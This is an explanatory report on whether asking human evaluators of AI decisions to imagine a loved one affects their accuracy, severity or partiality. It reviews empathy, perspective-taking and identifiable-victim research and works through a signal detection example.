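# Does imagining a loved one help people judge AI decisions?

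## What evaluators are asked to imagine, and how the effect is measured

A loved-one prompt asks someone to imagine that a decision would affect a family member, partner or close friend. Patients use a version of it when they ask a doctor what she would do if the patient were her own child. The same prompt can be given to people who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as raters who compare a chatbot's answers, officials who review an automated refusal, or auditors who look for patterns of error. The hope is that imagining a loved one will make them read more carefully and miss fewer mistakes.

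Imagining a loved one could help people judge AI decisions. It could also make them object more often to all decisions, including correct ones, or make them protective only of people who resemble their own family. Counting the errors people catch is not enough to distinguish these effects. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on empathy, punishment and moral judgment and did not involve AI, so it matters who took part in each one and what they had to judge.

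In this report, an *evaluator* is anyone who rates, reviews, audits or labels an AI system's output or decision. The *affected party* is whoever gains or loses from it.

### Where people judge AI

Developers use many of these judgments to train AI models. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank possible outputs of a language model, developers combine the rankings and use them to build a reward model that can score any output, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Anything that changes how annotators judge can therefore change how the model behaves. Each judgment may come from only a few people. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, two to six annotators (median two) compared each pair of training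 responses. They chose the better response and marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed.

In safety labelling, people judge whether content is harmful, and how harmful. Their ratings differ even without a prompt to imagine someone. In the data behind *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

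Reviewers and auditors examine decisions that a system has made or is about to make. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the overseer's task includes protecting fundamental rights as well as catching inaccuracies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), considers oversight effective only where human involvement tangibly improves outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give an example of several layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a system designer watches for declining performance across many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports.

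A loved-one prompt fits the radiologist's task easily because there is one patient to picture. The designer comparing error rates over thousands of scans has no single patient in view, so the prompt would have to introduce one.

### The instructions

Loved-one prompts can take many forms. A rater might read, "Before you choose, imagine that your father will act on this answer." A reviewer of refused loans might read, "Imagine that the applicant is your sister." A more elaborate prompt would ask an auditor to write down a particular person's name and keep that person in mind while reading the file. In *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this last approach with university students, who had to name a real friend, give the friend's age and gender, and then imagine the friend as a player in a money game.

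Psychologists have used three other instructions for decades. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) reproduces typical wordings from a 1997 experiment by Batson, Early and Salvarani, in which participants listened to a broadcast interview with a person in distress. The imagine-other instruction asked them to imagine how the interviewed person felt about what had happened. The imagine-self instruction asked how "you yourself would feel" in the same situation. The remain-objective instruction told them to stay "objective and detached" and not to imagine the person's feelings.

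In all three, the listener thinks, or tries not to think, about the affected party, who is the person in the interview. A loved-one prompt replaces that person with someone the evaluator loves. An evaluator who imagines her sister knows how her sister handles money and what a refusal would do to her, but much of this may not be true of the applicant. The substitution could make her more attentive and concerned, but it could also bring facts about her sister into her judgment of the applicant's case.

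There are two further reasons for caution in applying these results to evaluators of AI decisions. First, the 1997 wordings for imagine-self and imagine-other both told listeners not to worry about taking in all the information, which is reasonable in an experiment on emotion but bad advice for someone who has to find the error in a file. Second, McAuliffe and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical vignettes from their analysis, reasoning that people often mispredict how they would feel about events that have not occurred. A loved-one prompt is also hypothetical, since an evaluator asked to imagine her sister as a loan applicant knows that her sister never applied.

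Imagine-self and imagine-other may have different effects. According to *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, a trial with parents of children with cancer, earlier research links imagine-self to more personal distress, and imagine-other to less distress and more altruistic behaviour. A loved-one prompt is hard to classify because the evaluator imagines another person, but harm to one's own child may feel much like harm to oneself.

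The choice of comparison group matters as much as the wording. Suppose people told to imagine show more empathic concern (sympathy or compassion for someone in need) than people told to remain objective. McCullough explains in *Empathy* that this result can't show whether the first instruction raised concern or the second lowered it, and that a group with no instruction is needed to tell. That group is also the realistic baseline for loved-one prompts, because ordinary reviewers don't receive them. A good experiment would add a group that imagines the stranger in the file. Comparing "imagine the applicant" with "imagine that the applicant is your sister" then isolates what closeness adds to imagining.

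### Harmed, helped or at fault

The instruction "Imagine that someone you love is affected" doesn't specify how that person is affected. The loved one can be the person a decision harms, the person it benefits, or the person whose conduct is being judged, and research on close relationships gives reason to expect a different bias in each case.

In the first example, which concerns harm, a hospital's system gives the last intensive-care bed to one patient, and the reviewer imagines her father as the patient denied it. *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* reports experiments in which adults faced dilemmas where one person's death would save others. They opposed the sacrifice when that person was a relative or best friend, and leaned towards it when the person was a criminal or someone they disliked. A reviewer with the same inclination would object to the bed allocation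 even if it followed the medical evidence exactly.

If the system gives the father a bed that another patient had a better claim to, the danger is that the reviewer will miss the error. *Beyond the Pale* describes earlier findings that people who cheat to benefit a close relation or their own group often fail to acknowledge the strangers it harms. A reviewer who imagines that the file is about their own father can easily overlook the patient who lost the bed.

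The loved one can also be the suspect, as when a fraud-detection system flags a brother's benefit claim. In a pilot experiment by Xiang and colleagues, 136 students watched an imagined player split 100 yuan unfairly with a stranger and could give up some of their own money to punish him. They punished less when they had imagined a named friend as the unfair player. But in a later experiment in the series, participants punished a friend more for short-changing another friend than for short-changing a stranger. In five preregistered experiments with 2,170 participants, summarised in *The Relational Nature of Punishment*, people wanted authorities to punish close others less but punished close others more themselves. Stopping someone's benefits is punishment by an authority, so a reviewer is likely to be more lenient towards a loved one, although neither set of experiments involved an AI system.

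The effect of the role depends on what the system decided. A reviewer who sides with her brother will object when the system accuses him and keep quiet when it wrongly clears him. Psychologists call this *partiality*, giving a person more weight because of one's relationship to them. The prompt would therefore appear to make people harder on AI in an experiment that used only accusations, and easier on it in one that used only acquittals.

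### Accuracy, severity and parochialism

An evaluation of the prompt therefore has to keep three outcomes separate. *Accuracy* is the share of judgments that match an independent standard. A *severity shift* is a change in how readily people object, whether or not the decision is wrong. *Parochialism* is partiality that spreads from the loved one to other members of that person's group, so that the evaluator judges the same decision differently depending on whom it affects.

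Only accuracy requires a *criterion*, the standard that marks each decision as right or wrong. Sometimes a later event provides one. If an AI tool clears a head scan and surgery later reveals a bleed that was visible on the original image, the reviewer who objected was right. But later events don't settle every case. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

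A rule can also serve as the standard for judging decisions, provided people agree on it. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who objects has caught an error under the provider's rule, but the same objection can be a mistake under another standard. The employer may still think the process fair, and EU non-discrimination law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

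The natural way to check a judgment about what someone feels or needs is to compare it with that person's own report. Earlier research described in the cancer-parent trial scored family caregivers this way, by how far their ratings of a patient's symptoms differed from the patient's own. But a refused applicant's report can establish only that the refusal hurt, not that it was wrong.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by planting errors, so they know in advance which recommendations should be rejected. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the page always included a review that showed the problem. Five AI models judged the recommendations, but the method would work just as well with people.

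Some tasks have no independent criterion for checking whether a judgment is correct. Laux and Ruschemeier note that only another legal procedure can test the outcome of a legal procedure. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, make a similar point about hate speech labelling. They had some annotators talk through their own experience before labelling ambiguous posts, and those annotators rated the posts as more harmful. The conversation may have brought out meanings that other readers missed, or the annotators may have given the researchers what they seemed to want. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings fit both explanations.

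Agreement among raters is often a poor proxy for good judgment. Coyne argues that it makes sense as a measure when raters are all aiming at one standard, such as a fact or the designers' own view, but not when they represent a population that disagrees. Agreement also misses a shift that all the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when raters are under strain, checking against held-out ratings from the same raters cannot reveal the distortion. Similarly, if every rater is asked to imagine a loved one, they may all rate higher or lower but agree with one another as much as before. The majority verdict can also change with the choice of raters. In experiments for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

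Without a criterion, researchers should not make claims about accuracy, but they can still measure much else. To measure the severity shift, they can assign the prompt at random and compare how often each group objects. To measure parochialism, they can write pairs of files that differ only in who the affected party is. If the question is how a particular group of people would see an item, members of that group can rate it. Their ratings then serve as the criterion for *vicarious ratings*, in which an evaluator predicts someone else's judgment.

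### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Even with a criterion, a single accuracy score combines how well evaluators tell wrong decisions from right ones with how readily they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

An evaluator who flags a wrong decision scores a *hit*; one who flags a right decision raises a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that the evaluator flags. Two formulas combine them:

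d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is zero for someone who flags right and wrong decisions equally often, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The second, c, is the response threshold, which is positive for an evaluator who needs a lot of evidence before objecting and negative for one who objects readily. Both formulas assume that an evaluator's suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and another of equal width for wrong ones. If that assumption is wrong, a change in threshold alone can look like a small change in d′.

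People's threshold for saying yes can change even when their accuracy does not. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in the UK decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI recommendation and some without. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people distinguish present themes from absent ones, differed significantly between the conditions. Yet people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone. This task is very different from judging a loan refusal, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would have reported no effect.

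By contrast, the AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' study rejected more correct work when recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully the assistant had checked them. This lowered pooled accuracy from 80% to 70%, even though the models did not get worse at telling correct work from incorrect work (d′ was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one).

### A worked example

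In this invented example, a reviewer looks at 100 AI decisions, 20 wrong and 80 right, once without a loved-one prompt and once with it.

| | No prompt | Loved-one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Right decisions flagged (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 84 | 72 |

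Without the prompt, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. The reviewer catches 12 errors and leaves 72 sound decisions alone, so she judges 84 cases correctly. With the prompt, she catches four more errors but wrongly flags 16 more sound decisions, so she judges 72 cases correctly.

Most of the extra false alarms come from her lower threshold. If she had kept her original d′ and only lowered her threshold until she caught 16 errors, she would have flagged about 20 right decisions. She flagged 24, so roughly four of the 16 extra false alarms reflect poorer discrimination and the other 12 reflect a greater readiness to object. The fall in d′ could easily be chance, because there were only 20 wrong decisions and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.35. The change in c is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

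Whether she has become a worse reviewer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The prompt prevents four missed errors but adds 16 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a brain haemorrhage is plainly that much worse than taking a second look at a healthy scan. Chen and colleagues made the same calculation for their AI overseers and found that a detailed account of the checks was worthwhile only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

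The break-even point also depends on how many of the decisions are wrong. A reviewer who objects more is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. For example, if the reviewer's rates stay the same but only 5 of the 100 decisions are wrong, the prompt prevents one missed error and adds 19 false alarms.

Now divide the 20 wrong decisions into 10 about people like the reviewer's own family and 10 about other people. Without the prompt she catches six in each group. With it she catches all 10 in the family-like group and still six in the other, so the whole gain falls on one group. The overall hit rate of 0.80 is the average of a perfect score and no improvement at all. (A hit rate of 1 has no finite z value. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues also apply, is a small correction: add half a case to the count and one to the total, which makes 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.)

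The hits don't show which group the 16 extra false alarms fall in. Suppose the 80 correct decisions also split evenly between the groups, and she began with four false alarms in each. If all 16 new ones concern people like her family, she now objects to 20 of the 40 correct decisions about them, and her judgments about everyone else are unchanged. If the new ones split evenly, she raises eight more false alarms about people outside her circle without catching any more errors in their cases, and her d′ for those cases falls by about half, from 1.53 to 0.78.

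## Whether imagining one person makes evaluators care more

Imagining a loved one should make an evaluator care more about the person in the file, which should make her read more carefully. Psychologists have tested a version of the first step for about fifty years by asking people to imagine how a stranger in distress feels. On average, this adds little or nothing to the concern people would feel anyway. Recent large studies have also found little support for a related claim, that one identified victim moves people more than an anonymous one. Both lines of research used strangers, so they don't show whether imagining a loved one would have a larger effect.

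### Imagining, staying detached, or neither

McAuliffe and colleagues pooled 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including many unpublished experiments. Participants first read an imagine-other, imagine-self or remain-objective instruction, or received no such instruction. They then learned about someone in distress, whom the researchers presented as a real person, and rated how compassionate, tender and sympathetic they felt. The table gives the difference between groups as Hedges' g, where 0.5 means that the group averages are half a standard deviation apart.

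| Groups compared | Comparisons | Difference in concern (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other minus no instruction | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instruction minus remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine-other minus remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagine-self minus remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Imagine-other minus imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

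People asked to imagine the other person's feelings reported barely more concern than people given no instruction, and chance could explain the difference. People asked to stay objective reported clearly less concern than the no-instruction group. Only three studies compared imagining oneself in the other person's position with no instruction, too few for McAuliffe and colleagues to pool. The three effects were 0.06, 0.08 and −0.21, which show no sign of a benefit either.

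An online experiment published in 2018 by members of the same group shows what these numbers mean on a rating scale. The researchers registered their plan in advance and included all four conditions. On a scale from 1 to 7, concern averaged 5.67 among the 166 participants given no instruction and 5.07 in the remain-objective group. Trying to stay detached therefore lowered concern by 0.6 points, but left it well above the middle of the scale. Concern was 0.19 standard deviations higher in the imagine-other group than in the uninstructed group, and 0.06 higher in the imagine-self group. With about 160 people in each group, differences this small can easily arise by chance.

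Older studies looked more hopeful because most had no uninstructed group. Researchers usually wanted to know whether concern leads to helping, so they needed only one group with more concern and another with less. Most of the resulting gap of 0.68 comes from the second group holding back rather than from the effect of imagination on the first.

The 0.68 is probably too high as well. Of the 107 comparisons behind it, 90 were statistically significant, although the typical study had only about a 70% chance of detecting the effect. This suggests that some non-significant results are missing from the analysis. Statistical corrections for missing results gave estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. For the comparison of imagine-other with no instruction, every method gave an estimate between 0.03 and 0.10.

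A small benefit remains possible, since the confidence interval reaches 0.17. A study would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.08, and the median study of this comparison had 125 people in total. But an effect of 0.08 would be a rise of about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, which is a weak basis for a method of catching errors.

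McAuliffe and colleagues offer two explanations for why the instruction to imagine adds so little. Seeing someone suffer may arouse concern automatically, or people may imagine the sufferer's point of view without being asked. Under either explanation, people would already feel the concern that the instruction is meant to produce. McAuliffe and colleagues also allow that participants may have had little reason to try hard, and that a few lines of text may be too weak an intervention.

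### Where an instruction might have more room

The result applies most directly to situations like those in the experiments, where mostly college students in North America and Western Europe attended to one needy person whom the researchers had presented sympathetically. McAuliffe and colleagues advise against generalising much further. A reviewer on her sixtieth loan file of the day sees an income, a credit score and a reason code, and may feel nothing about the applicant. If so, an instruction to imagine could raise her concern more than it could for listeners who already averaged 5.67 out of 7.

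Her training may also have made her more like the remain-objective group than the uninstructed one. Many organisations expect reviewers to be detached. If that expectation lowers concern as the instruction to remain objective did in the laboratory, an employer could restore some of that concern by dropping it, without asking reviewers to imagine anyone. No experiment in the meta-analysis tested professional reviewers, so this is only an inference.

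In several experiments, including the online one from 2018, imagine-other instructions raised concern mainly among participants who scored low on agreeableness or on everyday empathic concern. These people may not take another person's perspective unless asked. A prompt given to a whole team of evaluators could therefore affect only a few of them.

The instruction might also backfire when the person in distress belongs to a group that participants see as different from their own. In those cases, imagine-other did 0.36 standard deviations worse than no instruction. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect a false positive, because the difference was not significant under a broader definition of an out-group and did not appear in the much larger set of comparisons with remain-objective instructions. Anyone testing a loved-one prompt should still check for this effect.

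Institutions do not always want evaluators to care more. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest encouraging legal decision-makers to remain objective, which is almost the opposite of asking them to imagine a loved one. They reason that sympathy can sway jurors' findings and lead people to favour one needy person unfairly.

### One victim with a face

A loved-one prompt also replaces a category, such as "refused applicants", with one particular person. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that a particular person's death stirs anxiety, guilt and awe that mostly disappear when deaths are statistical. Psychologists later called the resulting tendency to be more generous to identified victims than to statistical ones the *identifiable victim effect*.

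The effect of identifying a person is hard to test because identification usually reveals something about them, and donors may respond to that information. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment with 76 students. Everyone received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with an anonymous loser identified only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. The number told them nothing about the person, but those who drew it first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it later.

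The field version used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity. Small and Loewenstein's team paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter describing four families who needed a home. In one version of the letter, the charity had already chosen the family that would get the house. In the other, it had not yet chosen. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 when the choice had been made and $2.33 when it had not. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations in the laboratory and about 0.26 in the field.

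If the effect is real, a reviewer checking a refusal that an applicant has already received could feel more than a reviewer approving a rule that will refuse someone next month, even if neither knows anything about the person affected.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) used a much stronger contrast in *Sympathy and callousness*. They again paid people $5 for a survey, then asked them to donate to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa. Others saw a picture of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that their money would go to her. In the first experiment, with 121 people, donors gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. But the two appeals differed in several ways. For example, a donor might think that $5 can help one girl but makes no difference to a famine.

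Other conditions in this series are more relevant to people who review AI systems. When participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed. In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia received $2.38 when her story appeared alone and $1.43 when the hunger statistics appeared beside it. In the last experiment, participants gave Rokia less after doing arithmetic problems than after answering questions about feelings. An auditor who works through error rates and also pictures one affected person is much like the donors who saw Rokia's story with the statistics, so these results suggest that the calculation would weaken any effect of picturing that person.

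### Distress without more concern

The third set of experiments investigated which feeling was responsible. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked students at the Hebrew University to consider sick children who would die without an expensive drug. In their first study, 247 students read about either one child or a group of eight. They were given no further details, each child's age, the age and name, or the age, name and picture. For one child, average hypothetical donations were 47 shekels without any details and 84 with all three. The average was 73 with only the age and name, but this did not differ reliably from any of the other amounts. For the group of eight, the average stayed between 43 and 47 shekels regardless of the details given.

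In the second study, 112 students also rated their feelings. One identified child caused more distress (feeling worried, upset and sad) than one unidentified child, with ratings of 5.3 and 3.96 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ significantly (5.43 against 4.96), though with only about 28 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate rise in concern. But in a third study, where 78 students could donate real money, one identified child received about twice as much as eight identified children (6.37 shekels against 3.22) and caused more distress, yet ratings of sympathy and compassion were slightly lower. This study had no unidentified children, so its donations show a preference for one child over eight but do not measure the effect of identification itself.

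The American experiments also did not find greater sympathy. Small and colleagues asked donors how upset, sympathetic, touched and morally responsible they felt, and found no significant difference between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. Small and Loewenstein asked similar questions of 42 students who read the housing letter, and the answers were similar for the two versions. They noted that the students were not deciding about real money, which may have kept them from getting emotionally involved.

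So even the studies that established the effect offer little support for the idea that picturing a specific person increases empathic concern. They found larger gifts and, in Israel, more distress. Concern gives an evaluator a reason to get the applicant's case right, but distress can also be a reason to get away from it, by overturning the decision quickly or moving on to the next file. Kogut and Ritov did not try to determine whether their students were distressed on the child's behalf or on their own.

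### The effect shrinks

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the original laboratory results. The effect looked reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as a request for money for a photographed child who was poor and bore little responsibility for the need.

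Even this modest average may be an artefact of which studies got published. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies with methods that account for missing results, and their estimate fell to r = .002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. They then repeated the Rokia study with hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this replication as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%.

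Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited on Amazon's online work platform, and analyzed data from 1,835 of them. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that a single identified child attracted no more money than a single unidentified one. Distress and empathic concern did not differ either. With more than sixteen times as many participants as the original, this study was much better able to detect a rise in concern.

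The failed Rokia replication used hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues had people give away cash they had just earned. Defenders of the effect can reasonably object that a hypothetical gift may not engage the same feelings. This objection is weaker against Majumder and colleagues, because the study they repeated had also used hypothetical donations.

The response scales differed, however. The Israeli students could name any sum, while the Americans chose from $0 to $5 and gave about $3 on average, so many of them may have chosen the maximum, which could hide a difference. But the American scale was sensitive enough to show that participants offered less to identified Russian children than to identified American children, by 0.24 standard deviations.

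The replication of the appeal for Rokia found no effect, even though the appeal almost perfectly meets the conditions that Lee and Feeley identified. This weakens the argument that the effect is real but appears only in those conditions. If the effect depends on cash, a photograph and a blameless child, it is of little use to someone reviewing mortgage refusals.

*Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, supports *compassion fade*, the tendency to help less as the group in need grows. This would favour asking a reviewer to think about one applicant instead of a thousand, whether or not she knows the applicant's name. The findings conflict here too. In a signed peer review, Feldman, a co-author of both replications, lists a 2023 study in which people gave larger proportions when more children were affected. The review also lists a 2021 study by Byrd and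 Białek, who found no strong support for using identified victims to make people follow public health advice. That study is useful here because it did not depend on donations.

Researchers still use the idea. *A Life, Not a Nameless Victim* (2026) draws on the identifiable victim effect to investigate whether photographs of murder victims, taken while they were alive, influence jurors. For now, the large replications deserve more weight than the original experiments, which had few participants per condition. Giving an affected stranger a name and a face probably does little to increase an evaluator's concern.

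### From a stranger to a sister

Imagining a loved one might increase concern even when imagining a named stranger does not, because concern depends partly on how much the observer values the person in need. Batson and colleagues argued in 2007 that valuing someone's welfare is a source of empathic concern. Telling a reviewer that the applicant is called Daniel and is 34 years old gives her more detail but no reason to care about him more. She already cares about her sister, and she needs no photograph because she can recall her sister's face, her voice and the last time she was short of money.

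Evidence about weaker ties is less encouraging. Majumder and colleagues found that American participants felt no more empathic concern for sick children identified as American than for unidentified children, and felt less for children identified as Russian. People may assume that an unidentified child shares their nationality unless they learn otherwise. Kinship is a far stronger tie than nationality, so the experiment can't show whether imagining a sister would increase concern.

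Research on close relationships shows that picturing a particular friend can change behaviour. In Xiang and colleagues' money game, for example, students who imagined a named friend punished unfairness differently. But this difference can come from loyalty or a sense of what friends owe each other, so it is not a measure of concern.

The closest evidence about professional judgment comes from doctors. According to Kogut and Ritov, Redelmeier and Tversky found in 1990 that physicians considering an individual patient were more likely to order an additional test, and to spend time assessing the patient directly, than physicians considering a group of patients. Nobody asked the doctors to imagine a relative, but the finding suggests that thinking about one person can make a professional examine a case more closely, which is what advocates of a loved-one prompt hope for. It doesn't show whether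 the extra test was worth ordering, or whether the doctors felt more concern.

Testing the loved-one prompt would require a more careful measure of feeling than these experiments used. A reviewer who has just imagined her sister losing her home may give the highest possible rating for sympathy but feel all of it for her sister. Researchers would have to ask separately how much sympathy she feels for the loan applicant. If only the general rating rises, the prompt has increased her sympathy for her family but not for the applicant.

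## Whether imagining a person makes judgments about them more accurate

Imagining how a loved one sees a decision might help an evaluator understand what that person thinks, wants or feels, even if it doesn't make her care more. Experiments have found no reliable benefit from imagining another person's perspective, even among couples who have been together for years, though most people expect it to work. Asking the other person does help. All of this research measured how well people understood someone else's mind, and participants never had to spot a wrong AI decision.

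### Reading strangers

Eyal, Steffel and Epley report the largest set of experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described eight of their tests to 336 online workers, one test per worker. The workers predicted whether people trying to put themselves in the other person's shoes would score higher than people given no special instruction. About 68% expected those trying this to score higher, 16% expected them to score lower, and the rest expected no difference.

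The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers. Some named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, or chose the word that best described a pair of eyes. Others tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones in four-second videos, or decided whether people answering a question on camera were lying. Each test had an answer key, and accuracy was the number of correct answers.

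People who took the stranger's perspective scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on tests of reading strangers than people who received no instruction (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40 lower). They took longer and found the tests harder, so they were evidently trying. Of 16 comparisons, three showed a significant loss and one a significant gain, and the fake-smile test produced both a loss and a gain in successive experiments. Imagining clearly gave people no general advantage, but these results are too inconsistent to conclude that it reliably makes them worse at reading strangers.

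The lie-detection test comes closest to a reviewer's task, because each answer was either true or false. The 81 participants watched ten videos, half of them truthful, so guessing would give five correct judgments on average. Those with no instruction averaged 4.93 correct, and those who took the speaker's perspective averaged 4.80. The two groups' d′, a measure of how well they told lies from truths, didn't differ reliably either.

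### Reading a partner

Participants in these tests had little information about the strangers whose point of view they imagined. Eyal and colleagues therefore ran nine more experiments in which people had met the other person or already knew them well. After a short conversation with a stranger, some predicted which films, jokes or works of art that person would like. Others predicted their romantic partner's opinions or favourite activities. The researchers scored each prediction by how far it was from the other person's own answer.

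Again, imagining the other person's perspective made predictions slightly less accurate, by 0.16 standard deviations. Scoring the predictions by correlation or by the number of exact matches showed no reliable difference. Across all 25 experiments, people who took the other person's perspective were 0.23 standard deviations less accurate (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

The results for couples conflict. When people predicted how much their partner would like 37 activities, those who imagined being the partner did slightly better than the others in one experiment. In the next, with different couples, they did clearly worse, missing by 1.33 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.13 for the others. In an experiment on opinions, people who imagined being their partner matched 6.0 of the partner's 21 answers exactly, compared with 4.9 for people given no instruction. When the researchers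 repeated that experiment, the figures were 4.0 and 4.6. Across the five experiments with couples, imagining made predictions an estimated 0.16 standard deviations less accurate, with a confidence interval from 0.48 less accurate to 0.17 more accurate. Imagining could therefore still help couples a little, but the pooled results don't suggest that it does.

The effect on confidence depended on how well people knew each other. Imagining the other person made people less confident in their judgments about strangers, and slightly but not reliably more confident about people they knew. Couples were far too confident whether or not they were told to imagine their partner. In the first opinion experiment, both groups thought they had matched 12 or 13 answers exactly, about twice as many as they had.

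### Asking instead of imagining

The final experiment compared *perspective taking* (imagining what someone thinks) with *perspective getting* (asking them). In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, only the even-numbered ones, or only the odd-numbered ones.

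| What the predictor did | Exact matches (of 20) | Average error (points) | Exact matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even half | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd half | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Imagining the partner's day significantly increased the average error. Asking the partner reduced it, but only for the statements that the couple had discussed. The test favored asking, because people could ask the same questions the researchers would score them on. But the partner answered in conversation and the predictor still had to guess a number on a scale, which is why asking about everything produced fewer than nine exact matches.

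The predictors could hardly tell which method had worked. Those who asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.55 out of 10, and those who imagined, at 7.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a reviewer who feels that she now understands an applicant has little reason to trust that feeling.

### Why imagining adds so little

Eyal and colleagues argue that people's judgments become more accurate when they gain information. Asking the other person provides new information, whereas imagining that person draws on existing beliefs. Imagining can lead people to use different beliefs from among those they already hold, but these may be no more accurate.

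In one test, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants, who know where the violin is, estimate how likely Vicki is to look in the red container first. In four experiments, people told to take Vicki's perspective gave lower and therefore more accurate estimates. They had become less *egocentric*, meaning less inclined to assume that others share their knowledge or thoughts.

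Setting aside one's own viewpoint is useful when that viewpoint is the source of the mistake. But when two people think alike, one's own opinion is a good clue to the other's, and ignoring it loses information. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed they agreed completely. When Eyal and colleagues told people in their own experiments to assume this, the predictions became more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

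This explains why imagining often fails to help, but not why it sometimes made people's judgments less accurate. The researchers tested several possible reasons, including that people were thinking too hard or ignoring their first impressions. Telling participants to think hard did not significantly change their scores, and telling them to trust their intuition lowered their scores.

A loved-one prompt adds another problem. What a reviewer knows about her sister may not be true of the applicant, and she can't find out by imagining.

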